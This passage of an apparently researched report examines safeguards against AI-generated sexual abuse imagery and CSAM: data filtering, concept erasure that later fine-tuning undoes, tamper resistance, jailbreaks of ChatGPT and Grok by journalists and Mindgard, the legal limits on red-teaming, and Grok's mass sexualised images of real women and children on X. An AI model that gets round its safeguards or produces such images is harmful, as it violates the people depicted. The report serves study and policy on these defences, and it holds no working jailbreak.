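When the researchers adapted models to draw a particular child, filtering made no detectable difference to whether raters saw a child in glasses or recognised the child. This result is the most relevant to a pupil whose classmate has her photograph, or to a survivor whose old images still circulate. It is also the least certain, because it rests on three child actors, ten images of each from each model, and five raters from the research team, a sample small enough to miss a moderate effect.

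To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues used a cartoon character that did not exist when Stable Diffusion's training data was collected, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model produced 87 images out of 100 that showed the character wearing glasses. When they repeated the test with the letters of the character's name scrambled, in case the name had helped the model, 85 images did.

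Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. "None" is slightly too strong for their own data, given the remaining age gap. For closed models, a modest reduction may help more than it appears to, because the operator has other checks and can notice a user's repeated attempts. If a filtered model drew the forbidden combination on 23% of tries and later checks missed 4% of those images, fewer than one try in 100 would succeed. This is only an illustration, because Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, the 23% comes from a test with glasses, and the filtering and the later checks may miss the same images.

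Using glasses as a stand-in for sexual conduct could overstate or understate the risk, and researchers cannot run the real test to find out which. Sexual conduct involves bodies and poses, which may be harder than glasses to combine with a child's appearance. But commercial models learn from far more data, so more images of children would get past the filter, and these models are also better at combining concepts.

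Filtering also changed what the models drew for innocent requests. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures that include a face show children. Filtered models also made mothers look older. A less strict filter, which wrongly removed fewer images, fixed some of these problems and caused others.

### Editing a concept out of a finished model

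Concept erasure starts with a finished model and changes its parameters so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, which costs far less than training again on cleaner data. Most of this research uses diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove a little of it at each step. At every step the model can make two predictions, one that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it. The gap between the two is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Erasure gives the model a new target for prompts that contain the concept:

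New target = prediction without prompt − λ × (prediction with concept − prediction without prompt)

In concept erasure, the parameter λ sets how a concept's name affects the picture. The name has no effect if λ is zero and pushes the picture away from the concept if λ is above zero. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) explains that the widely used method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) makes the model's predictions match those it makes without a prompt. According to the paper, erasing "nudity" this way also disturbs related concepts such as "person", because the model does not represent each word separately.

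Erasure can also fail without any clever prompting. Every image starts from a different random pattern of noise, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) shows that a model that seems to have lost a concept on the patterns used for testing can still draw it from another pattern with the same prompt. Users get a new pattern each time they regenerate an image. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested erased models with inputs other than text and found them most vulnerable when the tester had full access to the model, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does.

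Later training is a bigger problem. People often adapt open models for innocent purposes, such as drawing their own pet. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then trained each edited model further on four photographs of a dog. They measured how often guns came back, both with plain prompts and with prompts from an adversarial test. Four of the methods show the range:

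| Erasure method | Plain prompts, before and after | Adversarial prompts, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| Co-Erasing (uses images as well as text) | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign (designed to survive later training) | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE (Li and colleagues' own) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

The dog photographs did not teach the model to draw guns, so erasure had probably suppressed the ability without destroying it, and further training weakened that suppression. Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, the small components that link words to parts of the picture. Some of these heads tend to return towards their original behaviour during later training, which undoes any erasure stored in them. SHACE leaves those heads unchanged and modifies other parts of the model.

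The plain-prompt rates are all multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 prompts. If so, ESD's failures rose from one to twelve, a clear increase, while SHACE and ResAlign differed by a single prompt after the further training. SHACE's advantage on adversarial prompts is much larger. But on a second adversarial test, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24% after further training on the dog photographs. A developer could therefore report that further training made the model less safe or safer, depending on which test they picked.

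These figures are for guns, and erasing nudity may be harder, since a model that can draw people has already learned most of what it needs to draw them nude. Li and colleagues also ran 4,703 prompts from a standard set of inappropriate requests through models with nudity erased, and an automatic detector still found exposed body parts in images from models treated with four earlier methods. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an erased painter's style returned after training on unrelated data, and notes that evaluations of erasure seldom check for this. Even SHACE is not guaranteed to withstand someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

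### Refusing, or drawing something else

A plain diffusion model turns noise into a picture whatever the prompt, so the closest it can come to refusing is to draw something harmless. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGen, a method from 2024, as blocking unsafe images regardless of the text. With this approach, the developer does not have to anticipate every word a user might try. The newer method with "unsafe-safe pairing" in its title gives the model a safe counterpart for each unsafe image, so that it learns what to draw as well as what to avoid.

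Models that handle both language and images can also learn to refuse in words or to reinterpret a request. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 reinterprets requests and produces a lower share of violating images, though its extra reasoning may explain part of that difference. In an open-weight model, further training can undo both refusals and erasure.

### When a better model is a less safe one

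Leng and colleagues compared two recent versions of Stable Diffusion with five newer open generators that handle text and images in a single system. They switched off all external filters to test the models themselves. Each model received 1,184 prompts chosen to elicit sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political images, and generated ten images per prompt. The researchers used an automatic classifier to assess the resulting 82,880 images.

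On the most detailed set of prompts, the classifier found 20% and 28% of the diffusion models' images unsafe, compared with 30% to 61% for the newer systems. This does not necessarily mean the newer systems had worse safety training, because the diffusion models often failed to produce a coherent picture. On a sample of 50 prompts with complicated wording, 80% and 66% of their pictures were garbled, compared with at most 4.5% for any newer system, and the classifier passed 99.4% of the garbled pictures as safe. Harmless versions of the same prompts came out garbled about as often, so the models were failing to understand the sentences. When the researchers translated one set of prompts into Chinese, the classifier found none of the images from either diffusion model unsafe.

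Part of the older models' apparent safety therefore came from their limited ability, and that kind of safety disappears as developers improve the models. The result also casts doubt on other laboratory tests. If a study counts every picture that isn't unsafe as a success, a safeguard that breaks the model will appear to work very well. Li and colleagues guarded against this by measuring image quality as well as erasure.

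The difference between the two types of generator is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. Their main classifier agreed with human judges on 89.2% of images. With their second-choice classifier, which agreed on 73.5%, one or two of the newer systems scored lower than the diffusion models on several prompt sets. Another open diffusion model, tested separately, scored about as high as some of the newer systems.

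Adding an external filter helped only somewhat. On the detailed prompts, the newer systems still produced unsafe images 30% to 46% of the time, and the diffusion models did so 15% and 19% of the time. The prompts also covered violence, hate and politics, which a filter for explicit images may not recognise, so these figures are not miss rates for sexual content.

Leng and colleagues also tested detectors of synthetic images, which check whether a picture was AI-generated but not whether it is abusive. Police and hotlines need to know whether a picture is synthetic when deciding whether a child in it may be in danger. The researchers made 14,000 everyday scenes with the same seven models and ran them through four detectors, two of them commercial. All four generally did worse on images from the newer systems. On one set of prompts, one detector recognised more than 81% of the diffusion models'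 images but only 48% and 60% of those from two of the newer systems.

Retraining one detector from scratch on images from all seven models raised its accuracy above 90% for each. When trained on a single newer system, it was nearly perfect on that system's images but poor on the others', so a detector may need retraining whenever a new generator appears. Longer and more descriptive prompts also made the newer systems' images harder to recognise, even for the retrained detector. Its accuracy on one newer system fell from 93% to 80%, while its accuracy on the diffusion models hardly changed. These rates are weak evidence of how far an investigator could trust a result, because accuracy on everyday scenes may not carry over to sexual images, and a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly on a set of fakes.

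### Do these safeguards raise the cost of abuse?

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that many abusers won't make the effort to retrain a filtered model, though they accept that a determined person can. A substantial fraction of abusers are teenagers with little technical skill. If the model they download can't generate nudity, they need the knowledge, images and patience to train it to. The paper compares this to online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14% even though the pirated files were still available.

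Kamachee and colleagues' best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. The developer trained version 1 on web images with little filtering, then filtered out adult content for version 2, released in November 2022. It appears to have dropped that policy for the XL version in 2023, after users complained. The researchers searched a large model-sharing site for sexual images and for altered models tagged as sexual. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

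| | Version 1 | Version 2 (filtered) | XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search hits for sexual images | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Altered models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-sexual altered models (implied) | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer models of every other kind. Only a factor of about 2.5 is therefore specific to sexual use. The rest of the drop reflects how few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. The filter may have caused that low uptake, as some users said they left because version 2 couldn't draw nudity. Others complained that it was bad at celebrities and artists' styles.

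Either way, version 1 was still free to download, so the figures show that people avoid a filtered model when an unfiltered one is available, not that fewer sexual images were made overall. The counts also cover all sexual content, most of which may not depict a real person. They do support the narrower claim that few people bothered to retrain version 2 when they could have. More might have tried if they had had no alternative.

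A more serious objection is that only one person has to restore a missing ability. Someone with the skill to do so can share the altered model, and the teenager can then download it or use a website built on it. Creţu and colleagues note that some services already offer to adapt a model to a particular person in one click. The argument that the effort of retraining deters misuse therefore depends partly on whether hosting sites take such models down, and partly on whether developers can make retraining difficult.

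Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate attempts to remove it through further training. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method, GIFT, that withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images while leaving the model able to learn harmless ones. A step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters, and a run of that length can take minutes, so GIFT would stop a casual attempt more reliably than a sustained one.

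*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) tests a protection trained into an open-weight model so that attempts to edit a protected photograph produce spoiled images. This would help the people in those photographs if it lasted. In three examples, one pass of further training completely removed the ordinary version of the protection. A version with tamper-resistance training still spoiled the edits after twenty passes, though less strongly. These examples show that tamper-resistance training can help, but three are too few to show how often it would.

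Kamachee and colleagues also rely on a 2025 study by O'Brien and others, which found that language models trained on filtered data were slow to relearn dangerous material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing knowledge explains this slowness. How quickly a model relearns something also depends on how its parameters respond to each adjustment. The researchers gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance, with little effort, by rewriting its parameters in a different form. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that filtering removed the underlying ability, and filtering may add little resistance of its own. Both studies concern language models, so neither settles the matter for images, but Creţu and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion.

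Developers of open video models could supply better evidence but mostly have not. Kamachee and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten popular families of these models and wrote to every developer. Two developers said they had filtered sexual content from their training data, one of them in a single sentence of its report. The model family described in that report still accounted for 62% of the sexual video models the researchers found on two sharing sites. None of the ten reported adding safeguards after training or testing how its model behaves once someone has trained it further.

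## Red-teaming and audits of live services by outsiders

Laboratory experiments usually test a model without the filters that a finished product includes. A company can change those filters at any time without telling anyone, so outsiders can learn how the product behaves on a given day only by using it. In 2026, journalists and security researchers repeatedly tested live products, mostly Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

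### Grok after the January restrictions

Grok produced sexualised images of women and some children on a large scale around the start of 2026. That January, Musk's social network X announced that Grok would stop generating such images in public posts on X, with further limits where they are illegal. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

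The six men and three women, based in the US and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the person pictured in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They also told it that the person had not consented, which removed the usual difficulty of detecting consent.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of reporters' 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok did so in 29 of 43 attempts. xAI answered detailed questions with a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and neither it nor X said whether anything had changed between the rounds.

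The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The evidence for an improvement is weaker still, because some attempts continued a conversation in which Grok had already complied and so were not independent. Reuters said it could not tell whether the drop came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness.

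It is also unclear how many of the 24 failed attempts were due to a safeguard. Only seven ended with a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases, Grok did not respond, returned a generic error or drew a different person who appeared to be invented. Filters may have caused some of these outcomes, and ordinary faults may have caused others.

Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's miss rates for sexual content. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported in the same month that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity.

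The sex of the person in the photograph may matter too. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* described earlier tests of Grok's image and video generator in which identical prompts produced nude or topless female celebrities but only mildly undressed men. After the January restrictions, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* made the opposite complaint. If the restrictions did protect women better, the Reuters test, carried out by six men and three women, would overstate the risk to a woman. Reuters did not publish separate results for men and women.

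The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Meta said its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate images, OpenAI said it had safeguards and monitored use closely, and Google's parent company did not reply.

### What Grok's users had made public

In June, reporters from the magazine WIRED went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website to material that users had already made. They found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a member of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. The companies did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from both sites.

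The "dozens out of hundreds" in WIRED's review can't be turned into a failure rate. Grok keeps creations private by default, so the public links include only what some users chose to share and exclude requests that Grok refused. The website also doesn't show when images were made, so some may be older than the latest filters. But WIRED's review has an advantage over the Reuters test because the requests came from real users with their own purposes, not from journalists.

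WIRED also tried the problematic requests on other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini rejected one and complied with another that involved a celebrity. Google declined to comment. Gemini had refused every request in the Reuters test five months earlier, but those requests were different, so the two results don't show that its safeguards had weakened.

Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. xAI told Canada's privacy commissioner about technical changes and extra checks, but the commissioner concluded that the companies had "not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards".

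### Mindgard, ChatGPT and Grok

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British security firm that specialises in red-teaming, reported a weakness in ChatGPT. An apparently harmless request led it to produce sexualised and violent images of adults who did not exist, according to a BBC report carried in Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard had previously made ChatGPT produce nude images of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new image it had made using a different method.

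Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images*. OpenAI then tried to block the request, but Mindgard easily got round the block. GMX's *ChatGPT can generate sexualised and violent images* reports that OpenAI said it had added further safeguards after the BBC contacted it. OpenAI announced more safeguards with Images 2.5 in September, so Mindgard's result may not apply to the current product.

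In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same jailbreak (a request that gets past a system's safeguards) also worked on Grok. The chatbot produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Axios saw a video of the jailbreak working, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios' reporters tried it. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Grok's maker, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, did not respond.

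Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, also said that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people on Grok, and that longer testing would turn up worse material. These predictions are plausible, but they come from someone whose business is finding such weaknesses. Axios does not describe any test on Grok with a real person's likeness.

A nude image of an invented adult may not count as a safeguard failure for Grok. Its terms of service warn of sexual content, and Musk has said it should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". The same picture from ChatGPT prompted OpenAI to add safeguards. A fair comparison of the two products would need a type of image that both companies prohibit, such as a nude of a real person who has not consented.

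### What a success or a failure proves

Most of these tests lack a denominator:

| Test | Attempts or items examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters on Grok, 14–16 January | 55 attempts | 45 sexualised images |
| Reuters on Grok, 27–28 January | 43 attempts | 29 sexualised images |
| Reuters on three rival chatbots | Number not given | No images |
| WIRED on public Grok links | Hundreds of links | Dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women |
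| Mindgard on ChatGPT and Grok | Number not given | Sexual and violent images |
| Axios on Grok | Number not given | Repeated refusals |

One success proves that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Mindgard's finding would be the same whether the request worked on the first try or the five-hundredth, and a security firm whose attempts all fail has no story to offer a newspaper. Reuters published a rate, but it applies to requests that nine reporters made up. Real users may ask for something more explicit, give up sooner or try harder.

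A failed jailbreak attempt is weak evidence that a vulnerability has been fixed. If a jailbreak works on one try in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten independent tries will all fail. The refusals Axios received are therefore compatible with Mindgard's video. The company may also have blocked the jailbreak between the two tests, or Grok may have treated the two sets of testers differently, since X had said that some restrictions would vary by jurisdiction.

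The refusals by rival chatbots have the same limits. If ChatGPT had refused all 98 of Reuters' requests, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be about 3%, and it would apply only to requests of that kind. ChatGPT refused requests in January, but by May Mindgard had used a different approach to get sexual images from it.

Retests with a published request are especially likely to mislead, because a company can block that request without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI's first fix seems to have done this. More convincing evidence of a repair would come from testing many new requests of the same kind, stating the number of attempts in advance, and repeating the test after each update. Of the tests described here, the Reuters retest came closest to this standard.

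### An audit of 155 services

Systematic comparisons across many products are rare. The largest is a 2026 audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng of 155 face-swap services, which put one person's face into another picture. Mai and colleagues report that 70% complied with requests to put a face on a nude image and 30% refused because of some kind of guardrail.

These are percentages of services, not attempts. A service that refused once might comply the next time, and a service with ten users counts the same as one with ten million. Even so, the results differ sharply from those for the big chatbots. A person whom ChatGPT refuses doesn't need a jailbreak if most face-swap services will do what they ask.

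Mai and colleagues point to SafeGen-Bench, a benchmark for video generators that accept both text and an image. Three of its ten categories (celebrities, privacy and sexual content) are relevant to NCII, but it doesn't test for nudification specifically.

### The test that nobody may run

The Reuters reporters could use their own photographs because adults can agree to take part in a test. Children can't give that consent, and US law bans outsiders as well as developers from generating CSAM, even for a test. Keeping an image as evidence may be another crime.

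Legal limits on testing for CSAM also exist outside the US. Germany punishes generating, possessing and distributing it, and EU rules have shaped much of the country's law, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026). Testers elsewhere in Europe may therefore face similar limits.

Some US states have made exceptions. Arkansas allows adversarial testing under its law on possessing CSAM, but *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that this gives no protection against stricter federal law. Legal uncertainty also deters work that may be legal. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the nonprofit would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Few AI companies discuss the subject publicly. Anthropic said that its experts red-team for child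 sexual exploitation material, but did not describe their method.

Testers use several substitutes, and each leaves something out:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing the concepts separately | Whether a model can draw children and can draw adult nudity | Whether it combines them, how often, and whether filters stop the result |
| Testing with text only | Whether a prompt filter recognises a forbidden request | Uploaded photographs, the output filter, and what the model would draw |
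| Using a classifier instead of a human viewer | Whether software flags the output | Anything the classifier misses |
| Inspecting the model without generating images | Whether someone has specialised a model for abuse | Filters around the model, and any service whose weights the tester cannot obtain |

The first substitute relies on image models' ability to combine concepts. It gives a sensible warning, but it can't distinguish a model that combines the concepts easily from one that almost never does. In Kale and colleagues' experiment with hair colour and glasses, the share of images showing both features rose from about 0.1% to 1.5% when the number of training pictures with glasses increased from 750 to 1,000. With another hair colour and a different way of generating images, it reached 27% with only 250 such pictures. All these models had learned from pictures of both features, so testing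 the concepts separately could have produced the same result for each model.

Text-only tests of whether a product blocks requests for child sexual abuse material are easier for developers than for outsiders. A developer can run the requests through its prompt filter with the image generator disconnected. An outsider testing a live product can't disconnect the generator, so the same request might return an illegal image. Using a classifier to judge the output spares people the trauma that seeing such material can cause, but the legal problem remains because the image still exists.

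Auditors can assess a model without generating images by inspecting its internal activity. Mai and colleagues describe one method, which feeds random noise through a model and classifies the activity this produces. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents this kind of assessment as a legal way for model-hosting sites to screen for models specialised in producing CSAM. The researchers did not possess any such models. The approach suits altered open-weight models better than guarded services, where auditors usually need to know whether a general-purpose model and its filters can fail.

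Mai and colleagues warn that any stand-in may mislead, because a model may represent the real material differently and offenders may adapt models in ways the stand-in doesn't capture. If a small amount of authorised testing showed which stand-ins predict the real result, other researchers could use those to test other products without generating anything illegal.

### Britain's authorised testers

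In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers", including technology companies and child-safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the proposal also covered non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

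The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. Section 111 provides the legal basis for a "technology testing defence", which would protect authorised organisations from prosecution. But Mai and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in November that the defence was not yet operational. The Act will not change what testers can do until it is.

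The government chose to put the detailed rules in secondary legislation, which ministers can amend more quickly than an Act. It also considered making serious breaches of safety conditions by authorised testers an offence punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group of experts to oversee data security, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing.

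The main argument for the scheme is that testing a model before release might prevent people from making abuse images with it. Without the scheme, charities and police can respond only after someone has made an image. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the head of the IWF said the change could be "a vital step". Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open-source models.

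A voluntary scheme may also achieve least there, because a developer with little interest in safety can decline to take part. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a demand that the government require developers to use the provision. The images produced in testing could also leak, and looking at them could harm the testers. Mai and colleagues note that generating a new image of a victim is itself a further violation, which is a strong reason to keep real children's likenesses out of any authorised test.

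The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for generating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. It provides a defence for people acting to prevent or investigate crime, for the security services, and for staff of the media regulator Ofcom carrying out its online safety work. The offence was not in force when the Act became law. The section does not name academics among those with a defence, so a researcher who obtained such a tool for study would need to show that the work served to prevent crime, or rely on the separate testing scheme.

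### The American safe harbour

The US has no equivalent, but Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has proposed a safe harbour law that would protect people from prosecution when they red-team models for CSAM in good faith. She told Mithani that testers currently work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders face no such restraint. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, she called for immediate congressional hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page.

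Pfefferkorn considers the quicker alternatives to legislation weaker. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal computer-crime law. A president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either the letter or the order. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but these would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

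One objection is that offenders could pose as testers. To address this, Pfefferkorn would restrict immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would make the immunity harder to abuse, but it would also exclude anyone the company hadn't hired, including journalists and academics. Developers' own tests could improve, but the public would gain no independent check on them. Licensing outside institutions, as Britain plans to do, would avoid that problem, but someone would have to vet and supervise those institutions.

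Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who think a safe harbour would reward large technology companies that deserve punishment. The least careful companies also might not use it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports changing the law but questions whether xAI is much interested in making its model safer. Legal protection would remove one excuse for not testing, and perhaps a real obstacle for some companies, but it wouldn't give unwilling companies a reason to test.

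Congress has shown some willingness to create narrow protections. The Senate sent the House a bill in May 2026 to shield approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* describes another bill, which would protect companies that screen their training data in good faith. These protections are easier to defend politically than permission to generate new abuse images. Mai and colleagues still found no US exemption for testing in November 2026.

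### Access for independent auditors

Legal immunity would not by itself give an auditor access to a product's internal workings. To an outside tester, a blocked prompt, a blocked output and a server fault can look identical, as they sometimes did to the Reuters reporters. An auditor with access to logs could tell them apart, and one who knew which version was running could tell whether a lower success rate followed a real change. Companies can also close a tester's account for breaking their usage rules, even if the tester intends to report the weakness.

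Outsiders who find a weakness also have difficulty reporting it. Computer security has established organisations that pass reports to the right company and coordinate publication after a repair. Mai and colleagues say that generative AI misuse has nothing comparable, and that such a system would fail for nudify services because they profit from the ability an auditor would report. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to fund rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems and to create a channel for disclosing those flaws.

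Auditors can't make up for the lack of access by reading companies' documents. Kale and colleagues checked public model and system cards for 14 widely used image and video generators. Five, including Grok's generator and Midjourney, had no card at all. Among the other nine, only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models explicitly discussed child safety and CSAM. The other 12 generators may still have child-safety safeguards, but without disclosures, outsiders have nothing to verify.

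The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require independent audits of certain AI systems, among other child-safety rules. Auditors could examine a company's filters, its records and its tests that use stand-ins for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They would also need an exemption from federal criminal law to check directly whether a product generates CSAM.

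## Samples of public output from Grok on X

Outside testers mostly write their own requests. Researchers need to see chatbots' output to learn what ordinary users obtain, but most chatbots show it only to the person who asked. Grok is an exception because anyone on X can mention its account in a reply, and its answer, including any picture, appears in the same public thread. Four groups collected these pictures in early 2026 and counted how many were sexual. The shares they found range from about 3% to 65%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

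### The case from December 2025 to December 2026

Grok's own website had offered a mode for adult content since August 2025, according to AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. During December, users on X increasingly asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs, and late that month X added one-click image editing. On 31 December, Elon Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many showed real women, and some showed children, with their clothes removed or in sexual poses. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to get such images.

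X responded around 8 January by limiting image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which sharply reduced the number of images. Verified users accounted for 22% of generations before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. AI Forensics complained that the change had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". About a week after introducing this limit, X announced that the account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Neither restriction applied to Grok's app or website.

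The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this case, leaving X as the target. Ofcom then planned to audit X and Grok with its own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its October update. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. It had set aside the duties to keep children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it had not reached even a provisional finding against X.

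The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In January 2026, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had done so before it deployed Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026, when a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

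French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, according to GBH's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices* (2026). Their investigation began a year earlier and now covers suspected complicity in spreading sexual images of minors and explicit deepfakes. Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, missed interviews in April, according to Euronews (2026). Investigating judges took over the case in May, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

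In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that the states accuse the company of deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued separately, alleging that abusers turned one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photographs into sexual images.

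### Making and publishing in one step

Before Grok joined X, someone who wanted to humiliate a person with a synthetic nude had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the picture in private, and distribute it somewhere else (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). On X, a single reply replaces these steps, because the photograph is often already in the thread and the output is public as soon as it is generated.

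This removes the gap between making an image and publishing it, when the maker might reconsider or keep the picture private and the site receiving the upload can scan it. On X, moderators who wait for a report always act after publication. The picture also tends to appear where the victim and her acquaintances will see it, because 95% of the mentions of Grok in AI Forensics' sample were replies to other people's posts.

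The scale was also new. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, whereas Grok posted millions of images in just over a week. These totals are not directly comparable, because the forum's videos were explicit and many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear. However, people could see Grok's pictures on X without having to find a forum.

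Combining Grok and X should also make prevention easier. A platform that receives an ordinary upload has only the finished picture, so it cannot tell that the woman in it was wearing a coat in the original. X had the original photograph, the request, the requesting account and the result before anyone else saw the image, and could have compared them. AI Forensics points out that European law was not written for this arrangement, because it treats platforms mainly as hosts of other people's content, which they must remove once notified.

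### Three estimates from the January surge

Nobody outside the company could examine all 4.4 million images one by one, so two of the groups classified some of them and extrapolated:

Estimated total = share of classified images that are sexualised × all images posted

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It counted images as sexualised if they showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The group used automated tools and manual review, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were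 sexualised, which comes to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period.

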